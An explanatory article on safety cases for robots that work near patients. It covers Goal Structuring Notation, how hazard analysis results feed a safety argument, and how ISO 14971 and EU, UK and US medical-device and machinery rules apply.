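# Safety cases for robots that work near patients, and how hazard analysis feeds them

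## What a safety case is and how its argument is written down

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases, as do suppliers of military equipment. In several of these industries, a regulator has to accept the case before the system may run. The same idea applies to medical equipment, including robots that work close to patients, such as a motorised walker that helps someone stand or an arm that passes things to a person in bed. Engineers can't make such a machine harmless in every circumstance, so they use hazard analysis to search systematically for ways it could hurt someone, then explain in the safety case why the measures against those dangers are enough.

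A widely used definition comes from Kelly (2003) at the University of York. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* describes the purpose of a safety case as showing, through an argument that is "clear, comprehensive and defensible", that running a system in a given context is "acceptably safe". Kelly uses "system" broadly, to cover anything from a network of pipes to a set of operating procedures. He includes "acceptably" because absolute safety is unattainable, so the writer has to persuade a reader that the system is safe enough, based on a stated notion of tolerable risk. The definition also refers to a context because almost anything is dangerous if used wrongly. Kelly's example is a house brick, which nobody can argue is safe without saying how it will be used.

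The UK Ministry of Defence words the definition slightly differently. Its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires a contractor to produce a structured argument and a body of evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". This wording omits "acceptably", but the ministry defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so the two definitions mean much the same thing.

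Both rest on claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the arm stops when the patient tells it to". Evidence is whatever people can cite to support the claim. According to ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's online guidance for its project teams, evidence can include facts, past experience, analysis, test results and expert judgement, and need not all be kept in one place. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, found that people tended to neglect the argument. They would supply hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes) without explaining how these related to safety. He wrote that an argument is unfounded without evidence, but that evidence also needs an argument to explain it.

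A safety case is different from a document with "Safety Case" on its cover. The Ministry of Defence calls the document a safety case report and treats it as a summary of the argument and evidence. Kelly argues that an organisation can have the document and still have no safety case, if the document contains no compelling argument.

A safety case is a type of assurance case, as is a security case. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by practitioners in the Assurance Case Working Group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system, service or organisation will operate as intended in a defined application and environment.

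### From rule book to argument

Safety law once consisted largely of instructions about what to build. In *The Development of Safety Legislation*, the Scottish judge Lord Cullen (1996) gave the example of Hartley Colliery in Northumberland. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine there broke and blocked the only shaft, and the 204 miners below suffocated. Two years later a new law required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets.

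Cullen granted that such a rule has advantages, since people know what they must do and an inspector can easily tell who has broken it. In *Safety Cases*, Wilkinson (2002), an Australian government official working on offshore safety, recalled British rules of 1965 that forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Many people credited those rules with a dramatic fall in accidents. Wilkinson doubted that anyone had done the research to identify the cause, and suspected that the rules would have achieved less without active inspectors.

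Cullen thought that detailed rules can go out of date, can't cover every contingency, and may weaken the sense of responsibility of the people who run the plant. Such rules also tend to be written in response to the last accident, but major accidents often come from several things going wrong together, and the same combination is unlikely to recur.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the alternative to a series of disasters, singling out the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 requires every nuclear plant to have a licence before it operates, and Wilkinson notes that a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case.

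A badly designed modification to a chemical plant at Flixborough failed and released several tonnes of hot, pressurised cyclohexane. The explosion killed 28 workers, according to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) by Barrell, then head of Britain's offshore safety regulator. Another chemical accident followed two years later at Seveso in Italy. British regulations of 1984 required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major hazards and had adequate controls. The regulator could demand improvements but did not formally accept or reject safety cases.

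The offshore oil industry stayed outside this system until the Piper Alpha disaster, in which leaking hydrocarbons ignited on the platform and killed 165 workers and two rescuers (Pape, *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*, 1992). Cullen led the public inquiry, which made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). The 1992 regulations went further than those of 1984 because an operator could not lawfully operate until the regulator had accepted the case. Barrell reasoned that onshore reports only had to give information, whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate, and it would be odd to require a demonstration without judging it.

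Under a safety case regime, the operator has to show that it has found the hazards and dealt with them, whereas under a rule book it could claim to be safe by pointing to the rules it had met. Barrell was explicit that the burden of proof stays with the operator. The operator may weigh a risk against the time, trouble and cost of removing it, and may stop where these become clearly disproportionate to the risk, but it must be able to justify stopping there.

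An offshore operator can be prosecuted for departing from the procedures in its own safety case, an arrangement that Cullen called "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". The writer of a safety case also still has to identify the detailed rules that apply and address them. Kelly treats such a rule as a safety argument that somebody else has already made, namely that meeting the requirement gives some degree of safety.

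### Hazard, harm and risk

A safety case must distinguish between "hazard", "danger" and "risk", which people use more or less interchangeably in everyday speech. Hawkins works through the example of an infusion pump that gives controlled doses of insulin, and the same pump at a bedside can illustrate the differences between the terms.

If the pump delivers too much insulin, the patient's blood sugar falls below the safe minimum. This is a hazard, a potential source of harm. The harm is the injury that may follow, such as a seizure or lasting brain damage, though the patient may be unhurt if a nurse notices in time. The Ministry of Defence also counts psychological injury as harm, which matters for machines that can frighten people without touching them. Severity measures how bad the harm is, and risk combines severity with the likelihood of the harm. A pump motor that overruns once a month,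 with an independent cut-off that catches it every time, may therefore carry much less risk than one that overruns once in ten years with nothing to catch it.

A safety requirement is a testable constraint on the system that prevents a hazard or limits its effect. For the pump, one requirement might be "The pump delivers no more than the prescribed dose in any hour." An engineer can test the pump against this requirement, whereas "The pump shall be safe" is too vague to test.

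The top claim in Hawkins's example is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and nearly every word needs defining. He ties "infusion pump" to one design document, so the argument covers only that pump. "Routine use" means use as described in the user's guide. "Adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard to as low as reasonably practicable, the same weighing of risk against cost that Barrell described. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can then say which of these definitions they dispute.

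### Toulmin's model of argument

The notations that engineers use for safety arguments go back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s set out the elements of an argument whose conclusion is likely but not certain. For example, a robot arm that hands a cup to a patient in bed must stop when the patient says "stop". In Toulmin's terms, the *claim* is that the arm will not injure a patient who has said "stop". The *data* are the facts that support the claim, in this case a set of tests in which the arm halted. The *warrant* is the reason those facts support the claim, in this case that an arm that halts quickly moves too little to cause injury. *Backing* is support for the warrant, such as measurements of how close the gripper comes to the patient. A *qualifier* gives the strength of the claim ("almost always"), and a *rebuttal* names circumstances in which the claim fails, such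 as when an oxygen mask muffles the patient's voice.

A deductive proof needs no qualifier or rebuttal, because true premises guarantee its conclusion. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues explain in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that the probable truth of the premises makes the conclusion probable. In their example of software testing, the tests may miss some of the safety requirements, the testers may depart from the procedure, or they may test a different version of the software from the one that goes into service. A good test report can withstand a fair amount of such questioning, but it cannot prove that the software meets its safety requirements.

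### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers long wrote their safety arguments in ordinary prose, and many still do. This can work, but Kelly reproduces a passage from a real industrial safety case that cites two other documents within two sentences and leaves the writer's claim unclear. He thought the larger problem was that the developer, the assessor and the regulator could each take a different argument from the same paragraph.

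Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s, presents a safety argument as a diagram instead of prose. The notation has six main elements.

| Element | Shape | What the author writes in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, as a full sentence that could be true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals beneath support the goal above |
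| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | The scope of a claim, or the meaning of its terms |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement the author relies on without supporting it |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | Why a claim or strategy is a reasonable one to use |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. An arrow with a solid head means "supported by" and runs down from a goal, through any strategy, to smaller goals and finally to solutions. An arrow with a hollow head means "in the context of" and links a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group forbids loops, so no goal can support itself. A context or assumption applies to the element it is attached to and everything beneath that element, whereas a justification applies to that element alone. A small hollow diamond under a goal's box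 means the author has not yet worked out how to support that goal.

GSN is the most common notation for safety arguments. The main alternative is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), named after its three basic kinds of node. A claim corresponds to a GSN goal, an argument roughly to a strategy, and evidence roughly to a solution, so someone who can read one notation can follow the other without much trouble.

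The case for the robot arm can start with five nodes. The figures are invented.

- The top goal: "The arm does not injure a patient who has said 'stop'."
- A context, joined to the top goal by a hollow-headed arrow: "The arm is handing a cup to an adult who is sitting up in bed and can speak audibly, and it moves at no more than 100 millimetres per second."
- A strategy beneath the top goal: "Argument from the distance the arm travels after the word."
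- A smaller goal beneath the strategy: "The arm comes to rest within 50 millimetres of its position when the patient finished the word."
- A solution beneath the smaller goal: "Stop-command test report."

Each node gives a reason to believe the goal above it, so following the diagram upwards from a test shows why somebody ran it. Readers can also check the numbers against each other. At 100 millimetres per second the arm covers 50 millimetres in half a second, so the robot has to recognise the word and brake within roughly that time.

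Kelly reported that companies using GSN found their arguments easier to understand and reached agreement on them sooner. This evidence comes from users' experience, not a controlled comparison, so it is hard to say how much the diagram helps. Drawing an argument in GSN lets other people see what the author is relying on, but the working group cautions that it does not establish that the argument is true.

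The engineers would find a gap in the robot arm's argument fairly quickly. Stopping within 50 millimetres keeps the arm off the patient only if the gripper was further away than that when the patient spoke, and people are most likely to say "stop" when the arm is already close. None of the five nodes deals with this. The engineers could add an assumption that the gripper always stays 100 millimetres clear of the patient, but an arm that hands over a cup has to come near a hand, so the assumption would be false in ordinary use. They would do better to broaden the strategy, add a goal under it claiming that contact at this speed causes no injury, and measure the forces. The context also restricts the argument to people who can speak audibly, so there is no safety case yet for the patient in the oxygen mask, and the engineers must either provide another way to stop the arm or keep it away from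 that patient's bed.

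## Why hazard analysis results are carried into a safety case

The argument for the cup-handing arm fails if the arm is already close when the patient says "stop", a situation its engineers had not considered. Hazard analysis is meant to catch such situations. It usually produces a table in which each row describes one departure from intended behaviour, its possible causes, its effect on people, the severity of that effect and a recommended measure.

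*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes a method in which the analyst also draws up three lists: the hazards, the safety recommendations, and the assumptions made during the analysis that experts still have to confirm. Numbered labels link the lists to the table. For example, one recommendation for MIRAS, a French robotic walker in the study that helps people stand up, walk and sit down, is to work out its worst-case power consumption in advance. The label on that recommendation links it to the hazard it addresses, a patient falling because the robot unbalances them, and to the table row where the analyst wrote it down.

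Such tables often lack likelihoods, which Guiochet describes as usually too complex or impossible to obtain. Without them, the reader can tell how severe a harm would be but can't judge how large the risk is.

### What the table leaves open

The following row is invented. It concerns a robot that supports a seated patient during an X-ray.

| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Step | The robot starts to lift the patient's arm |
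| Deviation | The robot moves before the patient's posture is stable |
| Possible causes | The posture sensor reports "stable" too soon, or the operator confirms too soon |
| Effect | The patient tips sideways and falls from the chair |
| Severity | Severe |
| Recommendation | Block all movement until the posture has stayed stable for two seconds |
| Assumption | The patient can sit unsupported for two seconds |

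Even if the team fills in every other row with the same care, a hospital can't yet conclude that the robot is acceptably safe. One reason is that the team may have missed other ways for the patient to fall. The patient might slump halfway through the lift, or the robot might let go before a carer has taken hold. Guiochet accepts that no single technique finds every hazard. In the MIRAS project, for example, a safety analyst and robotics experts first looked for hazards in a workshop. An analyst then went through models of the robot's tasks and found all the same hazards, plus others. One of these was the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an intervention, which matters a great deal in an emergency. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) argues that even established methods have difficulty covering hazards comprehensively,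 because many assistive tasks are complex and it is uncertain how people will behave.

The team also has to ask whether two seconds is the right wait. A patient with a tremor may never hold still for that long, while a patient with weak trunk muscles may sag during the wait, so that the measure causes the fall it was meant to prevent. Engineers face the same choice with MammoBot, a British research prototype whose two arms support patients with reduced upper-body strength during mammography. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) requires the robot to confirm that the patient's posture has been stable for "a minimum dwell time" before it assists. The paper doesn't give a figure, so somebody still has to choose one and justify it.

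Recommending the wait in a table doesn't ensure that the programmers built it into the robot, or that it still works when the operator presses an override button. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that an analysis of a design can lose much of its value if the finished system departs from that design. They also point out that their own measures depend on reliable sensing, a good user interface and sound integration of the parts.

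Finally, someone must judge whether the overall remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose the table lists 20 hazards, and each still carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury per session after all the measures are in place. Each risk might seem tolerable alone, but together they come to about 1 in 500, so a clinic that runs 500 sessions a year should expect roughly one injury a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the injuries are and how much patients benefit from the robot, and no one can settle either question by reading the table one row at a time.

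Under ASEMS, the minimum evidence for a safety case must show that the safety requirements came from thorough analysis and correspond to the system as designed and implemented. Project teams must also show that the system meets each requirement, or that something else adequately compensates where it doesn't. The minimum evidence also includes proof that the people in key roles were competent, which affects how far the hazard analysis table can be trusted.

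### Arguing hazard by hazard

Safety arguments usually follow the list of hazards. The writer claims that the system is acceptably safe because the risk from each hazard is acceptable, then supports the claim about each hazard in turn. Hawkins and colleagues call this best practice. For each hazard, the writer states what must be done to address it adequately and cites evidence that this was done, so the reader knows what each test report is for.

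The same principle helps the writer decide what to leave out. Hawkins and colleagues say the safety argument should include only material with a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. Otherwise, they say, writers tend to include anything that might conceivably be relevant to safety, and the argument becomes so large that its weak points are easy to overlook.

The insulin pump argument has five claims under its top claim, covering low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reactions to the pump's materials. The low blood sugar claim splits into three, for insulin delivered as a steady background dose, as a dose for a meal or correction, or while someone is priming the pump. The claim about meal or correction doses splits again into infusions that the patient commanded and infusions that the patient did not.

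Engineers using that last division could miss an attack on the pump, even though every infusion is either commanded or not. Some pumps take commands over Bluetooth, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that the definition may not make clear whether a dose triggered by an attacker counts as commanded. The engineers examining each branch could then assume that the other branch covers the attack.

A hazard missing from the list causes a worse problem. All five claims about the pump could be true, each with excellent evidence, while the pump injures people in a sixth way. Hawkins and colleagues therefore include an explicit assumption in their typical argument, "All hazards are completely and correctly identified", and warn that leaving out a hazard might invalidate the claim of safety. A reader can't spot the omission from the diagram, because the diagram shows only the hazards that someone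 found. If the MIRAS team had argued only from the hazards identified in its workshop, the argument would have looked just as complete without any claim about obstructing medical staff.

Guiochet's method concentrates on hazards that arise from the robot's tasks and deliberately leaves out electrocution and explosion, which existing standards already address. This is sensible, but an engineer who copied only those results into a safety case would have no claim about electric shock, one of the five hazards in the pump argument.

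Hawkins and colleagues propose a separate confidence argument, linked to the safety argument, that gives reasons to trust things like the hazard list. Its writer explains why the list is probably complete and correct, what doubts remain and why they are tolerable.

Another safeguard is to add arguments that don't start from the team's own list of hazards. Kelly sketches an argument for a new car braking system that covers hazards, compliance with law, standards and best practice, and the claim that the system is safer than existing ones. Checking compliance with standards could reveal a hazard that the team missed but earlier engineers had met. This offers less protection for a new kind of assistive robot. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues note that standards for industrial robots don't cover direct physical contact between person and robot, and normally rely on trained users.

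### What robot researchers plan to do next

Some researchers have used the results of hazard analysis to build a safety case. *Human-robot interactions*, a study of a robotic walker, uses its risk analysis results as input to a structured safety argument. Guiochet, Do Hoang and colleagues (2013), in *Model-Based Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interactions*, did the same in GSN for MIRAS, a robot that was by then in clinical validation. *Safety analysis and justification of human-robot interactions*, a thesis on a walking rehabilitation robot, continues from risk analysis to a safety case and then to an automatic assessment of how much confidence the argument deserves. Earlier, Guiochet, Martin-Guillerez and Powell (2010), in *Experience with Model-Based User-Centered Risk Assessment for Service Robots*, had listed structured safety documentation for certification among the benefits of their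 risk assessment method.

The MammoBot researchers plan to verify that the robot meets its refined requirements, then to carry out usability studies, simulation and eventually clinical trials. Stefanakos and colleagues present their results as inputs to this work and expressly not "as evidence of assured safety". They don't build a safety case or name one as a next step, and neither does Guiochet in the 2016 paper. Guiochet reports that his method has already served as a first step in building independent safety monitors for autonomous robots. He still plans to use it to define virtual worlds for testing mobile robots, and to complete its transfer to industry.

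In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) looked for ethical hazards, such as loss of privacy or misplaced trust, in a humanoid robot that reminds people to take medication and suggests exercises. They regard the argument for documenting ethical analyses in an "ethics assurance case" as relatively well established, but they don't write one. They plan a larger study with more diverse participants and a comparison with other methods.

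There are few papers here, and the walker studies are closely related, so they don't show how common either path is. A paper that doesn't mention a safety case is also only weak evidence that none exists. Guiochet's 2016 paper, for example, discusses MIRAS at length without mentioning its existing GSN argument. Researchers developing an early prototype also have less immediate need to persuade a hospital or regulator than those whose robot is already in clinical validation.

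Testing and trials would still answer some questions about the invented row. A test can show whether the robot waits for two seconds. A usability study can show whether patients sag during the wait, and may uncover a hazard that nobody had listed. Neither determines how much remaining risk a hospital should accept. A trial with patients also exposes them to the robot, so somebody has to justify the trial before any results are available. ASEMS similarly calls for a safety case report before user trials, because operating instructions may be incomplete and training only partial at that point.

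### Writing the case at the end or from the start

Developers often leave the safety case until the system is finished. *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, drew on experience in the aerospace, car, nuclear and rail industries and found that people often treated the safety case as "a post-construction presentation concern". A safety case written this late collects results that already exist.

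Writing the safety case after the design has stopped changing lets the writers describe the real machine and cite real test results without revising the argument every month. They can also take the structure of the case from the project's hazard log, a running record of hazards and their treatment. For equipment already in service, there may be no alternative. ASEMS provides for a retrospective appraisal of such equipment, which can use accident and defect records that a new design lacks.

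If the safety case is left until the design is complete, its writers may discover too late that they can't make a convincing argument. Kelly recounts that this happened when British Nuclear Fuels designed the Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield. The designers developed a firm proposal before passing it to the safety department, which found hazards serious enough to rule out a convincing safety case. An expensive redesign, which again left the safety case until the end, ran into different problems. The company reached an acceptable design only on the third redesign, when it made the safety case part of the design requirements.

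Kelly thinks a safety case written late often has a weaker argument, even when it succeeds. Its writers can't change the design, so they may have to rely on the low probability of a failure when a design feature would have been more convincing. In the X-ray example, a team that starts early could choose a chair with side supports that hold the patient up whatever the sensor reports, while a team that has already bought the chair might have to argue that the sensor is rarely wrong. By then people may also have forgotten why they made some choices, including why the wait is two seconds.

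Developers can instead begin with an incomplete argument and extend it as the design progresses. In the sequence Kelly describes, they issue a preliminary safety case after defining and reviewing the requirements, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one just before the system enters service. The preliminary version sets out the main hazards, the intended line of argument and the evidence they expect to collect. They can show it to the regulator and learn whether that evidence would be acceptable before collecting it.

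Wilson and colleagues use an experimental computer-aided braking system to show how an early safety argument can direct the hazard analysis. Their design had two advanced braking programs and a basic one to fall back on if both failed to produce a value. One early goal in the safety case was that no single failure should lead to a hazard. Another goal required an analysis of the design, so the engineers searched for hazards and then drew a fault tree for each one. They applied six guide words, such as "omission" and "late", to 11 data flows, which gave 66 deviations to consider. One hazard they found was braking out of proportion to the driver's demand.

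The fault tree for that hazard showed that a wrong value from either advanced program was enough to cause it, so the design did not meet the goal about single failures. An error in the basic program mattered only if both advanced programs had already failed to deliver a value. The engineers therefore added requirements that each advanced program "fail silent", meaning that it stops sending values when it goes wrong, and that the basic program be highly dependable. If they had drawn the fault tree after building the brakes, they would have found the same problem when it cost more to fix.

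Starting early also has drawbacks. Kelly acknowledges that people may question the value of a safety case written before any detailed design exists, and that the hazards and their risk ratings may well change later. The evidence for starting early is limited to professional experience, an illustrative example and a few accounts such as the one from Sellafield, since few practitioners are willing to publicise their failures. Kelly and his co-authors also developed the notation and software they recommend. But the reason for starting early doesn't depend on those tools. A team that has to defend the two-second wait from the outset can measure how long patients take to settle while it can still change the chair, the sensor or the wait.

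## Finding out what the certifier of a patient-facing robot asks for

A team building a robot that works near patients needs to know who will assess its safety and what the assessor expects to read. Most medical robots sold in the European Union are assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check manufacturers' products and documents. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses them. Neither EU nor US law requires a safety case for every robot that works near patients, but both require much of the material that would go into one. For a few kinds of health product, a regulator or buyer also expects the safety argument itself.

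### Which rules apply

Which rules apply to a robot depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it to do, and much less on how it works. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease or compensating for a disability. US law also defines medical devices by their intended use. A motorised frame that helps stroke patients relearn to walk is therefore a medical device, while a similar frame that carries an older person's shopping is a personal care robot.

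MammoBot is harder to classify. Its builders fitted purpose-made supports to two Franka Research 3 arms, a general-purpose laboratory model. The robot holds a patient in position for a mammography machine but doesn't take the X-ray. It could well count as an accessory, because the MDR also covers products that help a particular medical device do its job, and British law has a similar provision.

The supplier of a bare robot arm usually documents it as a component for whoever builds it into a complete machine. A company that adds supports and sells the result for use on patients becomes the manufacturer of a medical device. It then has to justify the safety of the whole robot, including the arm, regardless of which certificates the supplier provided.

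| Route | Main rules | What the manufacturer prepares | Safety case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical device, EU | Medical Device Regulation | Technical documentation, including risk management and clinical evaluation | Not required |
| Medical device, Great Britain | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Technical documentation, including risk analysis | Not required |
| Medical device, US | FDA premarket and quality system rules | A submission that depends on the device's class, and risk management records | Recommended for infusion pumps |
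| Personal care robot, EU | Machinery law, usually with ISO 13482 | Risk assessment and technical file | Not required |
| Industrial arm in a factory, EU | Machinery law, usually with ISO 10218 | Risk assessment and technical file | Not required |
| Health software, England | DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Hazard log and clinical safety case report | Expected |

The MDR comes close to requiring an argument, because manufacturers must justify, in their technical documentation, the solutions they adopted to meet the regulation's safety requirements. In practice, they can often submit a checklist that pairs each requirement with a standard and a test report, without having to explain how these together show that the robot is safe.

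### Rules in transition in December 2026

The MDR may soon change. The European Commission proposed reforms in December 2025. A Spanish health news article, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026), reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote in December on simplifying the regulation. Manufacturers must follow the current text until a new one takes effect.

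On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive. A company that plans to launch a personal care robot in spring 2027 should therefore prepare its documents for the new regulation.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that act as safety components in other products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), now in force, changed when those duties start. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to a table in the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties began.

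The AI Act now treats medical robots and machinery differently. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the act no longer applies directly to products under the Machinery Regulation. The amendment in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The act still covers medical devices, although the Commission may limit its application where device law already contains similar requirements. A robot whose posture detector relies on machine learning could therefore face different AI rules depending on whether it is a medical device or a personal care robot.

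Great Britain still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the EU directives that the MDR replaced. Northern Ireland follows the MDR. In the United States, the FDA's quality system rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality management standard for device makers, since February 2026. The standard requires risk management throughout the making of a product, and manufacturers usually meet the requirement by following ISO 14971.

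### How ISO 14971 works

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. BSI, Britain's national standards body, notes in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that risk management became an essential requirement for manufacturers under the European device directives. The current edition of the standard dates from December 2019, and BSI refers readers to a companion report, ISO/TR 24971, for extensive guidance on applying it.

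In the *risk analysis* for the invented robot that supports a seated patient during an X-ray, the team writes down the robot's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then looks for hazards, such as a lift that starts before the patient is steady. The standard separates a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. An early lift creates a hazardous situation only if someone is in the chair, such as a patient leaning sideways.

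The team then estimates how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. It can split the likelihood into the chance that the hazardous situation arises and the chance that the situation leads to harm. Suppose the robot lifts too early in 1 session in 1,000, and 1 in 20 of those early lifts makes the patient fall:

1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

The team would expect one fall in 20,000 sessions. If the team can't estimate a probability, which is often the case with a new robot, ISO 14971 lets it list the possible consequences and work from those.

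In *risk evaluation*, the manufacturer compares each risk estimate with criteria it has already set in a risk management plan. ISO 14971 does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two manufacturers could follow it correctly and disagree about whether the same risk of a fall is acceptable.

If the risk is too high, the team moves to *risk control* and considers its options in a fixed order. It first looks for a safer design, such as a chair with side supports. It then considers protective measures, such as an interlock that enforces the two-second wait. Warnings, instructions and training come last, because they depend on someone reading, remembering and following them.

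The team must verify that each measure it adopts is present in the finished robot and reduces the risk. It must also check whether the measure creates new hazards, as the two-second wait may do.

The risk left after these measures is the *residual risk*. If the interlock prevents nine out of ten early lifts, the estimate falls to 1 in 200,000. If a residual risk still fails the criteria and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may carry out a *benefit-risk analysis*, gathering data and literature to judge whether the medical benefits outweigh that risk.

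Stefanakos and colleagues cite estimates that tens of thousands of eligible women in the UK face substantial barriers to mammography because of restricted mobility, and staff can't hold them in position because of the radiation. MammoBot's substantial benefit to these women could justify some risk of bruising, but not a fall that a better chair could have prevented, since manufacturers can weigh benefit against risk only after they have run out of practicable controls.

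The manufacturer must also judge the residual risks of the whole device together, using a method it chose in the plan, and review the work before release. After release, it collects information from production and use and reopens the analysis when it finds something new. The MDR is stricter than the standard in requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, even where a risk already meets their own criteria.

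### What an argument adds to the risk management file

The records of this work make up the risk management file, which may consist of references to documents held elsewhere. ISO 14971 requires that a reader can trace each hazard through the file to its analysis, evaluation, control measures and their verification, and the decision on whether the residual risk is acceptable. Most of the file's contents have an obvious place in a safety case.

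| In the file | Its place in a safety case | What an explicit argument adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Context of the top claim | A limit that readers can hold every lower claim to |
| Hazards and the events leading to them | A claim for each hazard | Reasons to believe that the list is complete |
| Risk estimates and criteria | Context and justification | Why these criteria suit these patients |
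| Control measures and test records | Lower claims and their evidence | Why passing the test means the risk is low enough |
| Links between hazards, controls and tests | Arrows between claims and evidence | The reasoning behind each link |
| Verdicts on residual risk and benefit | Support for the top claim | How the separate verdicts combine |
| Information from production and use | New evidence, for or against | Which claims a new incident puts in doubt |

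An example from the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, shows how much can be missing between a requirement and a test. *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) describes an infusion pump whose battery lets the patient walk to the bathroom. Because the battery may run out, the safety requirement is that visible and audible alarms start between 10 and 15 minutes before it does.

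Testers can show that the alarms start on time if they use both old and new batteries and vary the electrical load, because battery age and load affect how fast a battery drains. These tests don't show whether 10 minutes is long enough for a nurse to finish another task and reach the pump, or whether anyone will hear the alarm in a noisy ward. If the alarm sounds too early, staff may learn to ignore it.

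Weinstock and Goodenough therefore start from the hazard. They claim that the danger from battery exhaustion has been adequately reduced because a caregiver receives notice "sufficiently soon (but not too soon)". They support this with separate claims about when the alarms start, whether the interval suits the clinical setting and whether people will notice the alarms, so the original requirement becomes one of three claims. The same structure would suit the two-second wait.

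ISO 14971 already requires manufacturers to verify that a control measure is effective, and an alarm that no one reaches in time isn't effective. A careful team would therefore put the missing study in its file. If a less careful team leaves it out, a reader would notice more easily in a safety argument, because the claim about the warning interval would have no evidence supporting it. In a file of several thousand pages, a passed test beside a requirement makes the work look finished.

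Similarly, ISO 14971 requires a check that the manufacturer has dealt with the risks from every hazardous situation it identified, but nobody has to argue, in a form others can challenge, that the list of hazardous situations is complete.

A manufacturer can gain these advantages without writing everything twice, by keeping the file as its evidence and adding a short argument that refers to it. Weinstock and Goodenough think a hazard needs less argument if it is minor or if the industry and its regulator already agree on how to handle it, so the manufacturer can concentrate on what is new about the robot.

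### Standards for medical and personal care robots

The international standard IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotically assisted surgical equipment. Another, IEC 80601-2-78, covers medical robots that interact physically with patients who have an impairment, for rehabilitation, for assessment, or to compensate for or alleviate a problem with movement. A walker like MIRAS fits that description.

Both belong to the IEC 60601 family of standards for medical electrical equipment and add to its general standard, IEC 60601-1. The general standard relies on ISO 14971 for decisions that depend on risk. It requires the manufacturer to identify the device's *essential performance*, meaning any clinical function whose loss or degradation would create an unacceptable risk. If a rehabilitation robot carries part of a patient's weight, that function is a strong candidate for essential performance. The standard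 also requires the equipment to stay safe after a single fault.

MammoBot doesn't fit neatly under either robot standard because it doesn't perform surgery or rehabilitation, although it arguably compensates for a lack of upper-body strength. The mammography machine beside it has its own standard, IEC 60601-2-45. A team in this position has to choose relevant requirements from several standards and justify the selection, so an explicit argument is more useful here than for a robot that one standard describes well.

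A separate standard, IEC 62304, sets out the activities needed to develop and maintain software. Manufacturers place software in class A, B or C according to the harm it could contribute to. Class C software could contribute to death or serious injury, class B to a lesser injury, and class A to no unacceptable risk. The higher classes require more work. For example, only class C requires a detailed design for every unit of code.

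Measures outside the software can lower its class. An interlock program belongs in class C if nothing else prevents a patient from falling, but the manufacturer may be able to justify a lower class if the chair has side supports that would hold the patient anyway. Buying a chair with such supports could save months of software work.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, robots that carry people and robots that physically assist them. Its replacement extends the scope to service robots in personal and commercial use but excludes industrial and medical applications, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, says the final draft was registered on 24 July 2025. ISO still listed it as a draft awaiting approval in June 2026, so manufacturers who plan to use the standard should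 check which edition is current before they start testing.

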